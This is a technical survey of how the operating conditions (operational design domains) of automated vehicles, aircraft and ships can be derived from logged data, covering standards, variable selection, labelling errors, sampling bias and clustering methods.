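# Deriving the operating conditions of AI systems from operational data

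## What a description of operating conditions is

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which developers intend an automated system to work safely, such as the roads, weather, light, speeds or altitudes. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers in aviation, rail and farm machinery now use it too. Experts usually write the ODD before the system exists. But vehicles and aircraft now log much of what happens to them, and some researchers reconstruct the operating conditions from those logs instead.

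The maker of a camera that reads lane markings and helps a driver keep to the lane might specify it for motorways in daylight. That specification is hard to apply. A motorway tunnel has no daylight, even at noon. Low winter sun is daylight but may blind the camera. The specification doesn't mention rain, spray from lorries or temporary markings at roadworks, and the maker may not have considered them. Even with better wording, the maker would still have to find out which conditions drivers use the camera in, because they can switch it on where they like. The evidence is a log with times, positions, speeds and perhaps some images.

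### Permitted, encountered and recorded conditions

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation on any road a person could drive). It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and whether particular traffic or road features are present. SAE's examples include a cruise control for access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and an automated vehicle that may run only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety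 Agency applies a similar definition to any AI-based system, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar definition for rail from a 2025 German specification.

One of SAE's examples shows that the edge of an ODD can depend on how long a condition lasts. A highway feature that requires visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where the lines are faint. It keeps driving by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the driver to take over. SAE does not count every brief change of this kind as an exit from the ODD, so an analyst cannot tell from a single logged moment without lane lines whether the feature was still within its ODD.

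The conditions an ODD permits can differ from those the vehicle meets. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) draws a related distinction in its standard 34503. Its "target operational domain" is the set of real-world conditions in which people expect to deploy a system, and its "current operational domain" is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. The target domain describes a place rather than specifying a system, as the ODD does. ISO is unclear about how the ODD and the target domain relate. It says in one paragraph that the target domain is often the larger set, in a later one that the ODD of a deployed system is expected to contain the target domain, and in the next that either is possible. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. Neither the target domain nor the current domain covers the conditions a fleet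 has met in the past, which may differ from what anyone expected of the place.

A toy case from Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* illustrates the sets. The road is a motorway, a regional road or a rural road, and the time is day or night, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 possible conditions. The maker of the lane camera permits only one of them, (motorway, day), but its customers may well have used the camera in four. If the log stores position but its clock is wrong, an analyst can recover the type of road but not whether it was day or night, so the recorded conditions are less complete than the encountered ones.

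A record of the conditions a system has encountered is never complete. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues argue in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* that only a simulated world can be recorded completely. A record of the real world is "incomplete, incorrect, uncertain" and limited to the observer's viewpoint, and combining several observers' viewpoints does not produce an objective one. For example, a perception system may be unable to tell a statue fixed to the ground from a pedestrian standing still. The paper also mentions measurements that match none of the object types the designers foresaw. Many implementations discard these measurements, so an object of an unforeseen type can pass in front of the sensors without being logged.

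### Variables and the relations among them

Christensen and colleagues divide an ODD into two parts. The taxonomy is the list of variables with their permitted ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude. The ontology is the set of relations among those variables: the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and the landing speed of an aircraft depends on weather and visibility. (Usage varies. Other authors use "ontology" for the whole catalogue of things, properties and relations.)

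In their notation, the variables span a space X, and each relation R selects the points of X that satisfy it. The domain is the set of points that satisfy every relation, the intersection of R₁, R₂ and so on. One of their small examples has two non-negative variables, x₁ and x₂, and a relation that limits their sum to 2. Each variable can then range from 0 to 2, and those ranges alone describe a square of area 4. The relation cuts the square along its diagonal, leaving a triangle of area 2. Half of the square is therefore outside the domain, including the corner where both variables equal 2.

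An expert can draw the triangle for two variables. When there are a dozen, some of which depend on the weather, the range of each may still be obvious, but Christensen and colleagues judge the relations between them almost impossible to define in advance. The main appeal of using data is that it helps with this difficulty.

### Scenes, scenarios and scenario categories

Speed, light and rain describe the world at a moment. Ulbrich and colleagues call such a snapshot a scene. It includes the fixed surroundings, the things that move or could move, what the actors and observers can do and perceive, and how these all relate. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, so it lasts for some time.

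de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, compared the definitions in circulation and proposed a stricter one. For them a scenario is a quantitative description of the "ego vehicle" (the vehicle from whose viewpoint the events matter), its static surroundings, the other actors, and every relevant event from the first to the last. They admit that "relevant" is subjective and that whoever composes the scenario has to judge it. This has a practical side for anyone cutting up a log, since two analysts with different ideas of relevance will cut the same drive in different places.

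A scenario category is a qualitative type of scenario, such as a "cut-in", in which a car moves from the next lane into the space ahead. A cut-in at 110 kilometres per hour with a gap of twelve metres in drizzle is a single scenario in that category. The category does not specify the speed, the gap or the weather. Engineers also use "logical" scenarios, which give a range for each variable, and "concrete" ones, which fix the values. According to *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), a real test drive contains one or more concrete scenarios, and an analyst can assign each to logical scenarios defined beforehand. If a stretch of driving fits none of the predefined types, the list needs a new entry.

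ISO distinguishes scenarios from the ODD. A scenario adds behaviour, events and triggers to the operating conditions, and it can lie inside the ODD, outside it or on its edge. For example, the same cut-in by another vehicle is inside the lane camera's ODD at midday but outside it at midnight.

### How experts write an ODD

A team writing an ODD for a road vehicle can start from ISO 34503, which provides a tree of attributes under three headings. Scenery covers zones, lanes, junctions, road surfaces and other fixed features. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, illumination and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The team uses these attributes to write statements that include a value, exclude it or allow it under some condition. ISO asks for objective boundaries so that different readers interpret them the same way. The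 writer chooses how far down the tree to go, so a city council's ODD for a procurement contract and a manufacturer's ODD for a safety case may differ in detail.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published an earlier taxonomy in 2020, which contributed to the ISO standard. The new edition, *PAS 1883:2025*, is now guidance for applying that standard. It adds detail on the grammar of the statements and includes more examples.

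In April 2025, ASAM, an association that standardises formats for vehicle development and testing, released OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD is a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions, designed for computers as much as for people. A team can write its description as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text data format, and translate between the two.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes, from ASAM's earlier concept for OpenODD, for handling conditions the writer never mentioned. Restrictive mode puts these conditions outside the domain, and permissive mode puts them inside. If the writer never considered smoke, for example, restrictive mode would forbid using the lane camera when smoke from a burning field drifts across the motorway, and permissive mode would allow it. The writer can choose one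 mode for the whole ODD or choose attribute by attribute.

For railways, Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* presents a tool in which experts write ODDs much as programmers write code, and recommends separate views of possible conditions, expected conditions and those the system currently supports. Such tools make an ODD easier to check against test data but do not supply its content. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place where a system runs.

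### What developers reported

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people in the car industry, for about an hour each, about how this work goes. Seven came from two supplier companies in Sweden and the United States, four from car makers in Sweden, China and Japan, one from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers sorted the interviewees' statements into themes, and a second group of three researchers checked the sorting. Four of the interviewees then reviewed the themes in a focus group, and the researchers published those that a majority of the focus group accepted.

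All 13 accepted SAE's definition of an ODD, and all complained that no standard format existed for writing one. Most also thought the definition incomplete, chiefly because it omits the vehicle's internal state, such as what its sensors can do. Nobody could say exactly what "good weather conditions" means, so two specifications that both use the phrase are hard to compare. There was no accepted way to show that an ODD was complete. People made assumptions about the operating context. A typical assumption was that some measured quantity behaves linearly. They did not record these as assumptions, so the engineers who built the functions could not tell them from facts. These engineers often had little part in defining the context.

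Interviewees also differed on the order of work. One described starting from the intended use, exploring where that use occurs, and deriving the ODD from the findings. Another started from a provisional ODD, chose uses that fitted it, and adjusted the two back and forth. When teams did not know the right context, they began with a very narrow ODD and widened it in small steps as they proved each extension safe, which led to long development or over-cautious systems.

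The study included only thirteen people, most of them from suppliers, so it cannot establish how common these problems are, and its focus group consisted of people who had already given their views in the interviews. It also predates ISO 34503 and OpenODD, which answer the complaint about format but do less to address the one about completeness. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, still found many open challenges and few established methods. Some of the interviewees' suggestions involved data. One interviewee wanted more diverse sensor recordings to help delimit the context, and another suggestion was a tool that would propose an ODD from the context, the requirements and the test cases.

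### The case for using data, and the first objection

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center give several reasons for deriving the description from records. Data can capture dependencies that no expert has written down. If certain altitudes and speeds never occur together, for example, the gap will appear in the records even if nobody can explain it. Some systems have been in service for years without an adequate description of their conditions, and their logs may be the best available source. A derived description can also change as new records arrive. The benefit might be more modest for the over-cautious teams in the interview study. They could count how often their vehicles encounter conditions just outside the ODD, which would give them some idea of which extension to test first.

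The first objection, which Christensen and colleagues raise themselves, is that data show only what happened. A derived domain reflects "where operational data are dense, not which operating conditions are safe". If drivers often leave the lane camera running in fog, the description will include fog, however badly the camera performs in it. If no one in the fleet has driven on a motorway at dawn in midsummer, the description will leave out that condition, even though it is harmless. The method also still depends on expert judgement, because someone must first label which records belong to the domain. Christensen and colleagues offer the result as a support for expert-written operational design domains (ODDs) and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

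Whether a derived description may ever serve as an ODD is therefore a separate question, so a neutral term is useful. A condition description is any explicit account of operating conditions, regardless of its origin or whether anyone has declared those conditions permissible.

### Groups, regions and distributions

A description derived from logs can take three forms. One is a list of groups, which is the easiest to read. An algorithm groups similar records, and an engineer looks through each group and gives it a name, such as "flowing traffic at midday", "queue in rain" or "empty road at dusk". Another is a region in the space of variables, with a boundary that encloses the accepted conditions. Christensen and colleagues define such a region by giving each recorded condition an influence that fades with distance, combining the influences, and accepting any new condition where the combined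 influence passes a threshold.

The last form is a probability distribution, which also states how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why frequency matters using a program that tells dogs from cats. The program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, so its accuracy is 94 per cent on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Similarly, if the lane camera fails more often in low sun than in clear light, its overall failure rate depends on how much of the driving takes place in low sun, which a region containing both conditions doesn't specify.

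In Wiesbrock's main example, automatic train operation, a modeler states how often each attribute takes each value and how the attributes depend on one another, and algorithms complete the model. Wiesbrock does not take his distributions straight from logs, but recorded frequencies can then be used to check the model.

An analyst can convert one form into another but loses information in doing so. Counting the records in each cluster gives a rough distribution. Keeping only the conditions whose probability density exceeds some level turns a distribution into a region and discards the frequencies. Christensen and colleagues discard them deliberately. Before drawing the boundary, they merge records that differ by less than the sensors' resolution, so a condition the aircraft met a thousand times shapes the region no more than one it met once.

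## Turning logs into a space of conditions

Before an analyst can group records or draw a boundary around them, each record must be a point in the same space, with a value for every variable. A raw log may instead hold positions recorded several times a second, hours of video and an occasional fault code. The analyst has to choose the variables, decide how much time one record covers, add information the sensors did not measure, and set how much a difference in one variable counts relative to a difference in another. These choices, made before any algorithm runs, can determine the result.

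### Choosing the variables

In the master's thesis *Creation of an Operational Design Document for the Autonomous Shipping Industry*, Huseynzade (2023) drafted an ODD taxonomy for ships and tried it on logs from Groke Technologies, a Finnish company whose equipment helps crews watch the water around them. A search for parked ships, using only a speed of zero, returned pictures that looked quite different from each other. When the search also required darkness and light traffic, the pictures looked more alike. Records that share a point in a one-variable space may therefore have little else in common, though the example only illustrates this and does not test it, because the thesis prints just two pictures per search.

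*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters of a domain into three groups. Environmental parameters lie outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust, or brightness and blur for a system that uses a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle. System health parameters cover whether the system must also work with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Each parameter has a range of allowed values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often those values occur over some period.

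The health group covers the system's internal state, which the car engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues found missing from SAE's definition. This group is easy to leave out when working from a log. In a space of only altitude and speed, two flights at the same altitude and speed are the same point, even if one had a failed sensor.

Some variables need reworking before the distances computed from them make sense. The times 23:50 and 00:10 are twenty minutes apart, but as minutes since midnight they differ by 1,420. Using the sun's height above the horizon avoids this problem, and it affects a camera more directly than clock time does. Near-duplicate variables also distort distances. If the list includes both air temperature and road temperature, a cold day counts almost twice.

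### Windows and outside data

A ship that rolls ten degrees to each side passes through zero twice in every cycle, so a single reading of its roll angle is a poor indicator of sea conditions. Huseynzade instead used the standard deviation of the angle over two minutes and, with advice from people in the industry, divided the values into no roll, minor roll (0.05 to 0.4) and major roll (above 0.4).

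The length of the window affects which conditions show up in the records. Suppose the lane camera from the previous section spends fifteen seconds in a tunnel. In a ten-minute window, the tunnel takes up 2.5 per cent of the time and hardly changes the average brightness. Keeping the minimum brightness captures the drop but not how long it lasted. Five-second windows would capture both, but they would produce many nearly identical records and split a six-second cut-in across at least two windows. Overlapping windows make a split less likely but count the same seconds more than once, which can distort frequencies.

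Analysts often take weather data from a separate source. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) starts with the position reports that ships broadcast by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). It adds ocean currents and wave heights from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past conditions that combines physical models with observations. The currents are daily values on a grid of one twelfth of a degree, about nine kilometres from north to south. The wave heights are given every three hours on a grid of about twenty-two kilometres. The paper interpolates both to estimate the current and wave height at each position report, then subtracts the current from the ship's velocity over the ground to get its velocity through the water. For example, a ship travelling at 12 knots over the ground with a 2-knot current behind it moves through the water at 10 knots. The interpolated values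 may miss a squall that lasted twenty minutes, even though they look as precise as the positions.

Joins can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Huseynzade's taxonomy distinguished harbours, rivers, channels and open sea, but the log held only latitude and longitude. The thesis therefore used a coastline dataset to divide the water into a "Free Zone" and a "Cautious Zone", the latter meant to cover water within ten kilometres of land. The algorithm joins the ten nearest points on the coast into a polygon and checks whether the ship is inside it, without measuring the ship's distance from land. A ship half a kilometre off a straight shore has all ten points on one side of it, so it would fall outside the polygon and count as being in the Free Zone. Huseynzade calls the algorithm experimental and did not measure its accuracy.

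### Scaling

Most methods for grouping records or enclosing them depend on which records are close together, and closeness depends on units. Take three records from the lane camera:

- A: 100 km/h, visibility 2.0 km
- B: 104 km/h, visibility 0.2 km
- C: 120 km/h, visibility 1.9 km

The straight-line distance is the square root of the summed squares of the differences. With visibility in kilometres, A and B are √(4² + 1.8²) ≈ 4.4 apart, and A and C are √(20² + 0.1²) ≈ 20.0 apart, so A's nearest neighbour is B, a record made in fog. In metres, the visibility differences become 1,800 and 100, and A's nearest neighbour is C.

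The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its range. If the speeds in the log span 100 km/h and the visibilities span 5 km, C becomes the nearer record. But if the fleet later drives through very clear air and the visibilities come to span 20 km, B is nearer again, although none of the three records has changed.

| Treatment of the variables | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
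| km/h and kilometres | 4.4 | 20.0 | B |
| km/h and metres | 1,800 | 102 | C |
| Divided by ranges of 100 km/h and 5 km | 0.36 | 0.20 | C |
| Divided by ranges of 100 km/h and 20 km | 0.10 | 0.20 | B |

Normalising removes the dependence on units, as Christensen and colleagues prove for their own method, provided that the normalisation bounds are converted along with the data. Whether 20 km/h should count for more than 1.8 km of visibility is still a judgement about the system, and an engineer can make it openly by fixing the bounds in advance.

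An algorithm's settings can also introduce a choice of units. In Christensen and colleagues' method, using fixed numbers for how quickly a record's influence fades amounts to choosing a unit of length. On a simple synthetic domain with normalised data, fixed settings gave regions whose overlap with the true region was only 19 to 29 per cent of the area that the two covered together. Setting the fading from the typical gap between neighbouring records raised the overlap to 86 to 90 per cent.

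### Images, embeddings and automatic labels

An image has millions of pixel values, and distances between images computed from them are nearly useless because a small camera movement changes them all. A neural network trained to give similar images similar lists of numbers can instead reduce each image to an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Alternatively, a model can label each image with terms such as "rain" or "dusk", which serve as ordinary variables.

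Automatic labelling is now practical for whole logs. The pipeline behind *M4World* (2026), a model that generates driving video, uses a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together) to describe the weather and time of day in each clip, but shows it only the first frame. Some clips last about a minute, so a clip in which the car enters a tunnel after ten seconds keeps its daylight label throughout. This may be harmless for training a video generator, but it would matter in a description of operating conditions.

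*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) reports the most detailed test of such labels against an ODD taxonomy. The test used ten images for each of 232 concepts, from road markings to kinds of hail, and measured how often a model named the right one. Given a flat list of all 232, OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 40 per cent of the time. Splitting the list among five prompts, each casting the model as a specialist in one area and spelling out steps of reasoning, raised this to 73 per cent but used more than 24,000 tokens of text per image. Asking for the type of road first and then for the concepts that fit it gave only 22 per cent, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73 per cent with the best prompt.

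Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for an onboard sensor but good enough for offline work that people check. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. But the images were easier than a log, because each showed its concept clearly and most were taken in daytime. Each image also had only one correct label, so the test could not count false detections. On Mapillary Vistas, a set of street images with fewer, more common types of object, 18 per cent of GPT-4o's detections and 29 per cent of Gemini's were false.

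Even modest error rates distort the apparent frequency of a condition. For example, a model might label 1,000 of 10,000 clips "rain" and the rest "dry". If a manual check of a sample shows that 80 per cent of the rain labels and 95 per cent of the dry labels are right, the true number of rainy clips is about 1,250 (800 labelled "rain" and 450 labelled "dry"), a quarter more than the 1,000 labelled "rain".

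*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger error in the other direction. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, was used to label about 200,000 celebrity portraits. It put 7,393 of them in the group "woman wearing a hat", compared with 2,947 under the dataset's own labels. This error also made a weakness in the image classifier under test look smaller than it was. The classifier failed to recognise a person in 69 per cent of the true group, but in only 38 per cent of CLIP's group. A correction based on sixty hand-checked images per attribute raised the estimate to 61 per cent. The correction assumes that the labeller and the tested system make their mistakes independently, but the paper's experiments show that this is not always true. Poor light, for instance, could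 easily cause both to fail.

### Rare, extreme, impossible and new records

Once the records are points, some will lie far from the rest, and an analyst has to decide how to interpret them. Kaakai and colleagues define categories for such points and illustrate them with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. Their example is a component used during take-off, made up of a learned model and the software and hardware that prepare its inputs and outputs. The component is specified for altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4, where the Mach number is the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. The model's own domain starts at 0 feet because there were too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on.

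| Category | Definition | Example for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain's statistical distribution, and correct with respect to the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a vertex of the domain, and part of the intended function | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
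| Infeasible corner case | A combination of extremes outside the intended function, and so outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | In the interior only because of an error in handling the data | The outlier above, with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain by the listed parameters, but outside it if a missing parameter were added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, where the model responds as if to Mach 0.225 because temperature is not a parameter |

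Kaakai and colleagues must mean that a corner case has two or more parameters at an extreme. Their formal definition requires "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too, but they say that the categories do not overlap, and elsewhere they speak of two or more parameters.

A record's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's domain or the component's. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains it. Domains can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the component is meant to serve them, records up to Mach 0.5 are outliers only because the limit is too low.

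A record's category does not depend on how rare the record is. The nominal point at 14,000 feet is in the interior, although few airports lie that high, and Mach 0 is an extreme value but a common one, because every take-off begins there. The category also does not depend on whether the model has learned from the record. Kaakai and colleagues call data out-of-sample when the model did not learn from them but must process them in operation, and most such records are ordinary. A novelty in their sense is more of a problem, because a monitor would need the missing parameter to recognise it, and once that parameter was in the list, the record would no longer be a novelty.

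The categories depend on a specification, which an analyst working backwards from a log does not have. If the analyst takes the ranges from the data, the largest and smallest recorded values automatically become edge cases. The analyst also cannot tell impossible conditions from unrecorded ones without knowledge from outside the log. In a log of take-offs, for example, the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is empty because there are no runways that high, while the strip below sea level is nearly empty because few of the recorded aircraft took off from such places.

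### Human terms and the system's own distinctions

The variables so far are all ones that people would think of. In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers should not rely too heavily on such variables. A learned component receives arrays of numbers, and the variations that cause it to fail may not be the ones that trouble a driver. Fog and rain are hard for people, but they may not be equally hard for an image classifier. Adding detail to a human description, or adding training data, would "plug a few more holes" and might create false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, then designing safeguards around the gaps.

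Ryan and McDermid's examples are a mural that an object detector mistook for a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Both conditions are easy to describe, so they are better evidence that people fail to predict which describable conditions matter than that the important conditions can't be described. Ryan and McDermid also concede that any findings would need translating back into real-world terms for a safety analysis, and that they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

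Gannamaneni and colleagues argue for variables that people can check. An engineer who learns that a detector fails on people in hats can collect more pictures of people in hats, whereas an engineer given a cluster of embeddings must first work out what its members share. The researchers compared their labels with three methods that search embeddings for groups of failures. The top group from each method contained many errors, but its overlap with any of the five worst groups under the dataset's own labels was at most 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the groups are identical. One method put 64 per cent of all the missed people into a single group, whose description was too generic to help.

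This comparison favours labels somewhat, because the reference groups were combinations of labelled attributes. A method that found a real weakness involving an unlabelled attribute, such as background texture, would have scored badly. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can find weaknesses only along the listed dimensions; it found the hats because the dataset happened to have a label for them.

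Ryan and McDermid are right that a list of conditions written by people will have gaps. It still seems more sensible to describe conditions in variables that people can measure, because nobody could check a boundary drawn in an embedding against a weather forecast. Embeddings could instead help find groups of failures that those variables do not explain. If someone can name what such a group has in common, that feature becomes a new variable.

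### How records enter the log

Good variables don't help if the records are a skewed sample, and the skew often depends on the conditions the analyst wants to describe.

Shipping has a well-documented dispute about this. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set rules for the strength of ships' hulls, publishes standard wave data for the North Atlantic. The older edition used wave heights sailors had estimated by eye. For the new one, IACS took the AIS tracks of more than 20,000 ships from 2013 to 2020 and looked up the reconstructed wave height at each place and time. *Comments on the review of the North Atlantic wave data* (2023), submitted by the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) and three other bodies, reports that the average significant wave height (roughly, the mean of the highest third of waves) fell from 3.41 to 2.61 metres between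 the editions. The height expected once in a century fell from 17.57 to 14.33 metres.

ICS objected that most ships choose routes around storms, so their tracks miss the worst seas. A ship may still end up in a storm because it answers a distress call, loses its engine or cannot outrun a change in the weather. IACS replied in *Comments on document MSC 108/19* (2024) that it had filtered the tracks only by type and length of ship, so they include whatever storms those ships met. It had left out only weather "where no ship was operating".

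Both sides have a point, because the tracks are good evidence of the conditions that a fleet with modern forecasts encountered in those eight years but poor evidence of what a ship without an engine might face. The Motorship's *IACS updates Rec 34 with new wave scatter diagram* reports that the IACS team itself found that avoiding bad weather significantly affected the statistics. The drop between the editions does not measure that effect, because the new edition also covers waters about 420 miles further south, which by IACS's calculation lowered extreme loads by 3 per cent on average. The sailors who supplied the old data also avoided storms, as *Uncertainty in wave hindcasts in the North Atlantic Ocean* (2022) notes. In September 2024, auditors for the International Maritime Organization found too little evidence that the new data represented North Atlantic conditions and recommended a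 revision, according to ICS's *Current status of IACS Rec.34/Rev.2* (2024).

Cancelled trips have a similar effect. If a ferry is due to sail on 100 days, 10 of them stormy, and the operator cancels 8 of the stormy sailings, only 2 of the 92 logged trips take place in storms. The share of stormy days estimated from the log is then about 2 per cent instead of 10.

Sometimes logs miss conditions because the recorder was not there. Operators of wave buoys in the Baltic take them in before the sea freezes. *Comparing a 41-year model hindcast with decades of wave measurements* (2017) describes a storm in February 2002 that a model reconstructed but the buoy missed because it was already ashore.

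Recorders that save only triggered events tend to over-represent difficult conditions. Suppose a car drives 900 hours in the dry and 100 in rain, and saves data only when it brakes hard, which happens once per 100 hours in the dry and four times per 100 hours in rain. The log will hold nine dry events and four wet ones, so rain appears to make up 31 per cent of the driving when the true share is 10 per cent. Counting the hours driven in each condition would correct this, even without video.

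Huseynzade's log has several of these problems at once. Each of its 1,063 entries is a detection of something around the ship, so a ship with nothing around it adds no entries. The thesis also used only data with diverse and interesting situations. Speed is missing from 576 of the entries, and these are more often calm. Of them, 207 (36 per cent) have no roll, compared with 68 (14 per cent) of the 487 entries with a speed. Discarding the incomplete entries therefore removes three quarters of the calm records and makes the sea look rougher than it does in the full log. One would expect the opposite from Huseynzade's statement that sensors and network connections commonly fail in remote areas and severe weather. Huseynzade suggests using empty cells in the table of speed and roll to decide where to collect more data. The cell for slow ships without roll is empty, but only twelve slow ships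 remain in the table after all this filtering, so the gap may be weak evidence of where the ships had been.

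## Grouping records into types of condition

A clustering algorithm groups records that lie close together, without predefined labels. An engineer then names the groups. Algorithms differ in what they assume about a group. These assumptions often matter little for common conditions, but they can completely change how an algorithm treats a rare record.

### Absorbing, modelling or rejecting a rare record

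Suppose the lane camera's log contains nine speeds: 5, 10, 15, 50, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 km/h. The three slowest records come from a queue, the five fastest come from free-flowing traffic, and the one at 50 km/h belongs to neither group.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between records and their centres. According to *Clustering*, a guide to the scikit-learn software library, this criterion assumes that groups are convex and spread equally in all directions, which is not always true. k-means also cannot leave a record out, so with k = 2 the record at 50 km/h joins the queueing group and moves its centre from 10 to 20 km/h, which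 is faster than any of the queueing vehicles. With k = 3 the record would get its own group, but the analyst would have to know to choose three.

A Gaussian mixture treats the log as a sample from several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, spread and share of the records. An older edition of the scikit-learn guide describes k-means as the special case in which all the distributions have the same spread. Fitting the mixture to the eight speeds other than 50 km/h gives the queue a mean of 10 km/h and a standard deviation of about 4, and free-flowing traffic a mean of 110 km/h and a standard deviation of about 7. The record at 50 km/h is nearer to the queue in km/h but further from it in standard deviations (9.8 compared with 8.5), so the mixture assigns it almost entirely to free-flowing traffic, whereas k-means assigns it to the queue. A record's shares of membership always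 add up to one, so this record looks typical unless its probability density, which is close to zero, is also checked.

*A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced DBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions of any shape. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of records instead of the number of groups. A record with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same group, along with their neighbours, and DBSCAN labels all other records noise. With a radius of 10 km/h and a minimum of three records, counting the record itself, it finds the queue and the free-flowing traffic and labels the record at 50 km/h noise. With a radius of 35 km/h, that record joins the edge of the queue, and with a radius of 50 km/h, all the records form one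 group.

"Noise" here means only that a record has few neighbours. The record could reflect a sensor fault, a dangerous condition or a harmless one that the fleet rarely encountered, and telling these apart is a separate problem.

### Compressing and grouping at the same time

Real traffic scenarios have far more than one variable. Three seconds of motorway traffic with nine vehicles, each with two position coordinates and two velocity components recorded 25 times a second, come to 9 × 4 × 75 = 2,700 numbers. A vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE) is a neural network that compresses such records and groups them in the same process. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, developed it for images, speech and video. For traffic it works as follows:

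1. An encoder turns the 2,700 numbers into a shorter list, of 64 numbers in the studies below.
2. A codebook holds a fixed number of entries, each of which is also a list of 64 numbers. The network selects the entry nearest to the encoder's output, and the position of that entry in the codebook is the scenario's category.
3. A decoder receives only the selected entry and tries to reconstruct the original 2,700 numbers from it.

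Training adjusts all the parts to reduce a loss with three terms:

L = ‖ξ − ξ̂‖² + ‖sg[E(ξ)] − z‖² + β‖E(ξ) − sg[z]‖²

Here ξ is the scenario, ξ̂ its reconstruction, E(ξ) the encoder's output and z the selected entry. The symbol sg means training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term trains the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the scenario. The second moves the selected entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the entry, with a weight β, often 0.25.

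For example, suppose the lists have two numbers instead of 64, the codebook has entries (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.9). The squared distances to the entries are 1.45 and 0.05, so the network selects (1, 1). The second term is then 0.05 and the third is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

Training relies on gradients, but selecting the nearest entry provides no useful gradient because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the selection unchanged. Van den Oord and colleagues get around this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output.

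*Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes fitting the codebook as similar to k-means. Like k-means, a VQ-VAE absorbs rare records, because it assigns every scenario to the nearest entry, however distant. Neumeier, Dorn and colleagues added a check for this in *Reliable Trajectory Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification with Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2024). They fit a Gaussian to the encoder outputs in each category and measure how far a new scenario lies from the centre, relative to the category's spread. If that distance exceeds a threshold, they consider the scenario potentially unknown.

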